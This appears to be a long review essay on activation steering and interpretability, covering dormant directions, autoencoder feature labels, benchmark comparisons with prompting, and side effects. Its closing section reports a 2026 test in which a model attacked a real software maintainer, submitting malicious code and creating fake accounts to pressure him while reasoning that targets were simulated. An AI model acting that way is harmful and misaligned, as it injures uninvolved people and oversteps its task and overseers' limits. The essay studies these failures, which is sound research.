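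Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), provides better evidence that quite different vectors can have similar effects. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven types of prompt for each. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Every type of prompt produced vectors that moved the average answer in the intended direction, and no type was clearly the best. But their effects on individual questions were much less alike, and for some pairs of prompt types, one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly. Venkatesh and Kurapath are therefore right that an average effect doesn't determine the vector, but vectors with the same average effect are not interchangeable.

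### Effects through unused pathways

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried to estimate how many directions have no effect. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied almost entirely within about 60 of their 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers treated the other dimensions as inert. But with one activation vector per prompt, 200 prompts could not have shown variation in more than 200 dimensions. A more basic problem, which the researchers acknowledge they did not rule out, is that steering along a direction can have a large effect even if the activations hardly ever vary along it.

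Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such directions dormant and show how they can mislead researchers who patch a single direction instead of a whole component. One of their examples is a tiny network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also contains $x$ but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

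Suppose a researcher wants to know which direction carries the number in this network. She runs it on 1 and on 5, then patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from the second run into the first. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output, has not changed, and the second unit is now 2, a value it never has when the network runs by itself. The change in output therefore does not show that she has found where the network keeps the number.

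The researchers found what looks like the same problem in GPT-2. They gave it an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to somebody. The model normally completes it with "Mary". An algorithm that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the output found one in an MLP layer that seemed to represent the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer widened it by 8%, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. If the rest of the model normally got the order of the names from this layer, patching the whole layer should have reduced the gap too. The layer might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because they would then expect cancelling signals in every MLP layer between two components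 that exchange the information.

Their explanation also accounts for another team's finding about editing facts. Researchers can change a model's answer about, say, the location of the Eiffel Tower by making a small, specific change to the weights of an MLP layer, and the team found that this works whether or not the layer seems to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can also work through a dormant pathway. The edit's success therefore does not show where the model stored the fact.

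In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think such directions are just facts about how networks represent information. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for misleading directions, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test in the tiny network to the third unit alone, which both sides agree is the right direction. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction.

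This result depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues left it short, although they mention that the original code restores its length. When the length is restored, the output reaches 5 and the third unit passes the test, contrary to their belief that this would strengthen their objection. But the misleading combination of the first two units also passes, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give.

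They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching a direction in an MLP layer made the model answer with the other name at most 4.2% of the time. In their own work on a different task, such patches produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time, and they would treat 4% as a failure to find anything. This is a fair objection to the claim that the direction controls the answer. But the patch nearly halved the gap between the model's scores for the two names, while patching the whole layer did not. This is still good evidence that patching can create an effect of its own.

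Steering vectors made with the contrastive recipe are less vulnerable to this problem. A dormant direction is about equally active on both sets of prompts, so the subtraction mostly removes it. Algorithms that search for a vector by its effect on the output lack this protection. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, the size of the change doesn't reveal the problem either, because patching a learned direction never moves the activations further than the natural difference between the two runs.

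Makelov and colleagues think that patching the vectors passed between layers, where most steering takes place, is also less risky than patching inside an MLP. They found a direction in these vectors that they trust to represent the order of the names. Earlier work on the circuit had shown them where to look, and they confirmed the direction's role with further experiments on the model's internals. Its effect on the answers would not have been enough evidence on its own, since the misleading direction also affected them.

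### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no real prompt would produce. A model's vocabulary and input length are limited, so it can accept only a limited number of prompts. The activations it can produce without steering are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and steering would have to land exactly on one of them to match a real prompt.

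The researchers proved that a steered activation almost surely doesn't match the activation from any other prompt. They treated the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. In common architectures this function is analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. They therefore only needed to construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero to show that random starting weights give an exact match with probability zero. An earlier result let them extend this to trained models. The proof covers vectors made with the contrastive recipe. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to do so at the next.

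Requiring a prompt to reproduce the steered state exactly is a very demanding standard. Adding a millionth to a single activation would almost certainly also produce a state that no prompt reproduces, but it would hardly ever change an answer. The theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same answers as steering.

The experiments also provide evidence of how unusual steered activations are. They used three small models and an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but after steering it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the closest natural activations were far away. When the researchers made it accept the closest token anyway, it usually returned the original prompt. Steering had apparently moved the activations away from their normal values without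 bringing them near those of a different prompt. However, the algorithm only searches prompts of the same length as the original, and nobody can search all the longer ones.

If steered activations are this unusual, researchers who study them learn how the model responds to states it never reaches by itself. This can still be useful. Neurosurgeons learned a great deal about the brain by applying a weak electric current to it, but when a patient's hand moved, they did not assume that the patient had decided to move it.

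### Coffee and coffins

Features from a sparse autoencoder usually come with a label. If amplifying a feature labelled "coffee" makes the model write about coffee, the label seems right. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined such features in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had written the labels after reading texts that activate each feature.

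The basic results held up. One feature, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering, and with coffee when the researchers amplified the feature.

A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature apparently represents the letters "coff" and has little to do with the drink. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature responded to "morsel" and "morals".

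Some features had effects that their labels and activating texts would not have suggested. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 changed this to soccer, and the model chose tennis only at strength 2. Amplifying a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three reported strengths.

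Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee" but responded to different words and had different effects. In one layer, the researchers found five features with labels about coffee or drinks, and chose a list of ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

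Ronge and colleagues selected these examples, so they do not show how often labels are wrong. Not all of them count against steering, either. The funeral sentence helped to correct a label, because "the drink" and "the letters" lead to different predictions about it. Getting coffee after amplifying the feature would have fitted both interpretations. A steering experiment is much more informative when the researcher tests a case where two rival interpretations lead to different predictions. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they checked whether their "toxic persona" feature responded more to jailbreaks that involve a character than to those that don't.

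Ronge and colleagues think that, for safety, what a feature represents matters less than how changing it affects the output and whether people can predict that effect. Like Byrnes, they cite the example of drugs, which regulators approve based on careful trials.

### How often steering goes wrong

Steering vectors have given very uneven results. Braun tested them on questions with two possible answers and found that steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

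He found a partial explanation in the geometry of the vectors. A steering vector averages the differences in activations between many pairs of prompts, and this average can represent the individual differences poorly. Suppose half the pairs differ by $(1, 3)$ and the other half by $(1, -3)$. The average is $(1, 0)$, whose cosine similarity with each is only 0.32. Behaviours whose individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average were easier to steer and had fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. A developer can calculate both measures before steering the model.

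Behaviours that were hard to steer with vectors from one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with vectors from the other types too. Braun concludes that the model does not represent these behaviours along a single direction, so no single vector can capture them well. We therefore learn a little about the model's internals from the failure to steer it.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, looked for a similar predictor and didn't find one. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including extraversion, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the success of steering. This result may be compatible with Braun's, because he measured something else. In his experiments, two things predicted success: how closely the directions of the individual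 differences agreed, and how large the gap between the averages was relative to the spread. Two averages can be far apart even if the individual differences point in many directions. Braun also measured shifts in the probability of a fixed answer, while Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 judge free text.

On their scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for public figures, whom the same model could imitate much better with an ordinary prompt. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. As the strength increased, the intended trait usually became stronger and then weaker again, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. This may be partly because very little of the user's question is left in $h'$ when $\alpha v$ is much longer than $h$. Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument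 is also limited to low strengths, because an effect that rises and then falls is no longer proportional to $\alpha$.

### Tracing a vector through the model

Steering can also be the starting point for finding a mechanism. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated how vectors that control refusal act inside three models with two to eight billion weights. They ran each model on the same text with and without the vector, and estimated how much every connection between its components contributed to the change in output. They then kept only the most important connections and set all the others to their unsteered values. The share of the steering effect that remained is

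$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the steered next token to the unsteered one. $C$ stands for the connections that the researchers kept, $M$ for all connections and $\varnothing$ for none. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of the effect, while the rest of the connections preserved almost none of it.

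In two of the models, the researchers compared vectors from three methods. One method took the usual difference of averages, and the other two trained a vector, one on examples of the intended answers and the other on pairs of better and worse answers. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but about 90% of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. A circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%.

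This is much stronger evidence for equivalence than similar scores on a single trait, since it compares how the vectors work. It also makes the lack of a unique vector less worrying. Cosines of 0.10 are low, but well above the 0.02 or so typical of two random vectors in a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in the smallest of these models. The three vectors probably share a part that matters and differ mainly in parts that matter less, like $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ in the example with two numbers. Their most influential coordinates overlapped more than chance would explain, which is consistent with this.

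Cheng and colleagues then examined how the vector affects attention. An attention head calculates scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier position in the text, and values, which determine what information it takes from there. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels made steering only about 9% less successful on average, while holding the values at theirs made it 64% less successful. So the vector mostly changes what information the heads pass on, and has little effect on where in the text they get it.

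Apart from a scaling factor, the vector's direct contribution through each head is the same for every text, so the researchers could calculate it from the weights and check which tokens it would make more likely. For one head in Gemma 2 2B, these included words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". All three vectors gave similar words, although one had made no sense when the researchers converted it directly into tokens. Another head removed such concepts. The researchers chose these words from the top 20 for each head, and the full lists are less tidy, but the experiments with attention scores and values do not depend on these words.

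The study covers a single behaviour and one layer in each model. It also leaves the MLPs largely unexplained, although removing the vector's direct effect on them made steering about 45% less successful. The smallest circuit has around 900 connections, far more than anyone has explained individually. Because Cheng and colleagues traced how an added vector spreads through a model, they can't say whether the model uses the same connections when it refuses a request without steering. They could find out by tracing a circuit for ordinary refusals and comparing it with the steering circuit.

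## Do better explanations give better steering?

Since 2023, several groups have tested whether the researchers who can explain the most about a model are also the best at changing its behaviour. Most of the results suggest that they are not, which is evidence that steering a model and understanding it are different abilities.

Nobody can measure understanding as a whole, so these groups used narrower substitutes, such as finding where a model stores a fact or describing what a feature responds to. When better explanations don't give better steering, either understanding doesn't help with steering or the substitute was a poor measure of understanding.

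### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME, a well-known method for editing facts in a language model, is based on the idea that you should find where the model stores a fact before trying to change it. Its designers used a technique called causal tracing to find which layers matter most for facts on average, and then edited one of those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it.

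Causal tracing starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which in this example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then copy the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back,

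$$E = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If $E$ is close to 1, those layers were carrying the information.

The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, already got right. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, repeating the edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. For instance, an increase from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

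Tracing where a model stores a fact barely helped predict which edits would succeed, though it should have helped if the best place to change a fact is where it is stored. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

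ROME worked so well, however, that there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. The researchers' further tests are more convincing because they left more variation to explain. They tried four editing methods on several other tasks, such as erasing a true fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these tests, the layer edited explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest in a task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

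The best layer to edit can differ from the layers that store a fact because every layer adds its output to the same vector. Suppose the layers that store the fact add 5 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit elsewhere adds 8 to the score for "Chicago". If every other token has negligible probability, "Chicago" gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95, though the model still stores the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. They admit that this is puzzling, because swapping whole layers usually ruins a model.

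Tracing was still of some use for editing because it drew attention to the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle"), and ROME works better on average when it acts on that token. The study also covers only short factual sentences and models that were already small for 2023. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

### Prompting against the interpretability tools

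Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They adapted four tools for reading activations so that each could also steer the model: sparse autoencoders, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The two lenses use the model's own output step to convert a middle layer's activations into scores for tokens. To steer with a lens, the researchers raised the score for a word such as "yoga" and converted the scores back into activations.

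The experiment tested ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and snow, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An intervention counted as a success if the topic appeared in the answer. A language model also rated how coherent the answer was, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

When steering left coherence close to normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors had worse trade-offs between success and coherence. For example, one answer steered with an autoencoder said the coolest wildlife the speaker had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. In the three models that could follow instructions, all of these methods did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic.

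The probes' failure is the most informative. They distinguished sentences about a topic from other sentences with 100% accuracy, for every topic and model, but they were poor at making the model write about that topic. The researchers think the probes had often learned accidental regularities in the training sentences.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found the same gap on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts from the labels of autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models and made 144 training examples for each. They tested how well different methods could detect a concept in text and how well they could steer a model towards it.

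The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For steering, the models answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), how well it followed the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

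$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores 0 if the user had asked for a recipe and didn't get one. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
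| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The researchers could evidently recognise a concept in a model's activations without knowing how to make the model produce it.

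Prompting's lead is less informative because, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?*, Google had trained these models to follow prompts but not to respond sensibly to an added vector. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing a tool, but it can't show that studying the models' internals doesn't help, because prompting might have outperformed even steering based on a perfect account of the activations.

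The autoencoders may also have steered badly because they were poor explanations. Their labels came from an automatic process that tends to pick out single words and miss broader ideas. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) cites another benchmark, in which autoencoder features were worse than supervised methods at identifying the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. If better explanations give better steering, we should expect features that explain little to steer badly.

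### After AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the autoencoder feature whose activity best predicted it and kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these features scored far higher than in AxBench, and on several sites it scored about the same as LoRA. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and it still scored higher than steering.

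Better explanations seem to have improved steering here, but the new labels don't account for the whole gain. The researchers also tested the selected features with their old labels, and these still steered better than randomly chosen features. So part of the gain came from picking features that were easier to steer with. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas they report that AxBench had used one for all.

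Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the prediction most directly. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability by having a language model describe its features and then predict from the descriptions which new texts would activate them. They compared this score with the autoencoder's steering score from an AxBench-style test.

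The rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298. In a randomly chosen pair, the more interpretable autoencoder would steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among autoencoders with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most, though each of these groups contained only 15 autoencoders.

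The researchers got much larger improvements by ignoring what the features meant. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next token, and kept the features with the largest effects. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. Their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that interpretability no longer matters among the best features. The correlation they report, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement. An autoencoder that steered badly at first had more room to improve, so the more interpretable ones may still have steered better after the features were selected.

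A closer look at prompting has led to better steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. An ordinary steering vector changes every token's activations by the same amount. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. So the researchers let the activations determine the strength:

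$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v.$$

They trained $w$, $b$ and the vector $v$ to imitate successful prompts. The method did better than earlier activation steering on three benchmarks, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench.

Here an observation about how the model works clearly led to a better intervention. But imitating the model's mechanism more closely did not always help. For some behaviours, a single direction approximated the prompt's effect poorly, and training the method to produce the right text could then work better than training it to match the prompt's activations.

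Sparse features have also had some success. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered answers towards six levels of a scheme that teachers use to classify learning tasks. Optimising sparse features scored best on five of the six levels, measured on AxBench's scale. The lead over optimising without sparse features was small, for example 0.950 to 0.907 on one level and 1.399 to 1.389 on another.

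By October 2026, activation steering had still not overtaken prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation method made a model express the concept more strongly than a good prompt did without doing more damage overall. One version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score in the larger model by 1.30 on the two-point scale, but the model's other scores fell by an average of 0.12 after rescaling. Methods that learned their intervention from examples usually had better trade-offs than those that calculated a direction from activations. This advantage comes from training, which does not require anyone to know more about the model.

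These tests used AxBench's concepts, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often too fine-grained. They are a good test of whether a method can get a model to mention a bridge, but a weaker test of whether it can change a model's values.

### Turning values up and down

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic turned each of 29 features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet up and down and gave the model multiple-choice tests. The features had labels related to social bias and political ideology.

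The steering strength ranged from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on a broad test of knowledge. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model became unusable. The usable range was the same for all 29 features, which Anthropic had not expected.

Within this range, many labels correctly predicted the main effect. Turning the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature up from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Doing the same with "left-wing political ideologies" lowered it by 47 points.

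The labels were much less useful for predicting what else would change. The pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a feature whose label was about immigration raised it by only 4. Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although a reader of the label might have hoped for a decrease in gender bias.

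Anthropic points out that the texts that activate a feature need not correspond to the effect of amplifying it. The labels gave real information about what activates a feature, but a person steering the model most needed to know what amplifying it would do.

Turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The multiple perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% while accuracy on the test stayed about the same. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly.

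A third feature, "political neutrality and independence", is harder to judge. Turning it up raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic takes 50% to be neutral, but a model that picked answers at random would get the same result. Turning the feature up also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 points.

In a small additional experiment, Anthropic tried to shift the same political answers with prompts. Prompting was about as precise as steering with features. Knowing which feature to turn up therefore gave no clear advantage over prompting, although Anthropic tested only 29 of the millions of features it had found.

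### Effects on everything else

Later studies looked for side effects more systematically. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, used five activation steering methods to make three models more willing to answer harmful requests, less biased or less prone to making things up. They then measured how much the models' scores changed on tests of other behaviour:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y'_d - y_d\big)^2}.$$

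Here $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on test $d$ before and after steering. Because the formula squares the changes, an improvement on one test can't cancel a decline on another.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, but it greatly changed social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements. Steering against answers that contradict a given text made Gemma 2 2B more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B more right-leaning. A developer who predicted Llama's shift from Gemma's would have got the direction wrong.

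Fine-tuning may make precise steering harder. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had not been fine-tuned, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Tests of unrelated abilities can miss damage to behaviours closely related to the one being steered. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities but became less safe under adversarial prompts.

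These studies show that better understanding has more room to reduce side effects than to improve the intended change, which is usually easy to produce. For example, InhibitFT could reduce political spillover because researchers had first located the neurons to freeze. However, nobody designed these studies to test whether better understanding reduces side effects.

### Where knowing the mechanism helped

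Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, used causal evidence to decide which attention heads to steer. They wrote pairs of prompts, such as a question with an instruction to answer in prose and the same question with an instruction to answer in verse. For each head, they ran the model on the prose prompt, patched in the head's activations from the verse prompt, and calculated

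$$\log p(\text{verse answer}) - \log p(\text{prose answer}).$$

The heads with the highest values did the most to make the verse answer likely. The researchers then steered the top-ranked heads and compared the results with those from steering heads chosen by linear probes or at random. They tested three models on three tasks: answering in verse, refusing requests and criticising a poem instead of flattering its author. An answer counted as a success only if it got top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

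Averaged over models and tasks, the success rates were as follows.

| How the researchers steered the heads | Heads chosen by causal effect | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference of averages | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Replacing activations with an average | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Using a trained intervention | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Causal evidence helped most with the difference of averages. It added little when the intervention was itself trained, presumably because training can produce the behaviour even from less suitable heads. The kind of causal evidence also mattered. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of switching them off, steering was no more successful than with random heads.

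The averages cover 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including many that nobody would use. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time for all but one pairing of model and task. But good settings sometimes made the choice of heads unimportant. Steering a random 3% of heads stopped the flattery every time on the original prompts, and for some tasks and models, steering all the heads worked equally well. Verse depended on far fewer heads, so finding them was more useful. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect localisation to matter more for complicated aims, such as controlling several concepts at once, but did not test this.

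Knowing the mechanism has also helped with unlearning, which means training a model to lose a piece of knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues used earlier findings to restrict this training to the components that look up a fact when a model recalls it. The unlearning was harder to reverse by retraining than when they trained components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. It also held up better when they changed the format of the questions, and it had fewer side effects.

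This is compatible with the editing results. An edit only has to outweigh the stored fact, which it can do from almost any layer. Unlearning has to remove what is stored, or later training may bring it back, as it did with the bilingual model's Korean.

Understanding and steering are only weakly related when the goal is to get a model to mention a topic or adopt a style, and the correlation of about 0.3 among autoencoders is probably a fair indication of how weakly. The relationship seems stronger when a change has to stay narrow or be hard to undo, although only a few studies support this. A developer can get more verse just by asking for it, but knowing which parts of the model retrieve a dangerous piece of knowledge will probably help her remove it rather than merely stop the model from repeating it.

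## Can a model answer as steered and still not be under control?

A model can reliably give the right answer about a dangerous action and still take that action while working on a task. Researchers saw this in 2026 in simulations that replayed a test in which a model had attacked a real person. Even without this case, good answers would be only partial evidence of control, because of the general limits of testing.

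Suppose a developer steers a model away from some harmful behaviour, and it then passes all 300 tests she gives it. If the model fails each test independently with probability $p$, the chance of 300 passes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so she can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, $n$ passes in a row support an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Even a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

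The bigger problem is that this limit applies only to situations like the ones she tested. Her 300 short questions about hacking are very little evidence of what the model will do six hours into a programming job with internet access. To predict its behaviour in such jobs, she needs a reason to think that whatever made it pass the test will still operate in them. She could test it on a random sample of real jobs, or find the mechanism that makes it refuse and check that this mechanism also operates in long jobs. Failing that, she can limit the damage, for example by cutting off the internet, which may well be her best precaution but doesn't give her control over the model itself.

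### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's own *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

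During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about this, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. A model working on a long task has to summarise its progress now and then, and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

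With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But its attack rate didn't change, and even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack or prepared to continue it in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction changed the model's behaviour a great deal, although the facts that made the instruction sensible had not changed it at all. Stopping the attack in 22 of 25 runs would be a good result in most steering experiments, but it is a poor one for control. Besides the three failures, a developer who has to forbid each harmful action by name can protect people only from the actions she has thought of.

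Models other than Mythos 5 also showed this gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, as it does with political questionnaires. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap, all of them from Anthropic.

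A direct question may also make a model consider something it would otherwise ignore. In the runs where a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, so models may have carried out some attacks without weighing the harm. Steering a model's answers to moral questions could improve every answer without changing how often the model considers such questions while it works.

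When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it took dates in 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were fake, though the year was 2026. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

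The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and so favoured whatever conclusions let it finish. This explanation is plausible, but they had no detailed information about the training and describe their evidence as fairly indirect.

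### Two zeros

To find out how common such attacks are, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model is working on a cybersecurity challenge and has already failed several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column gives the most common kind of reason in the models' written reasoning when they did not go that far.

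| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
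| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

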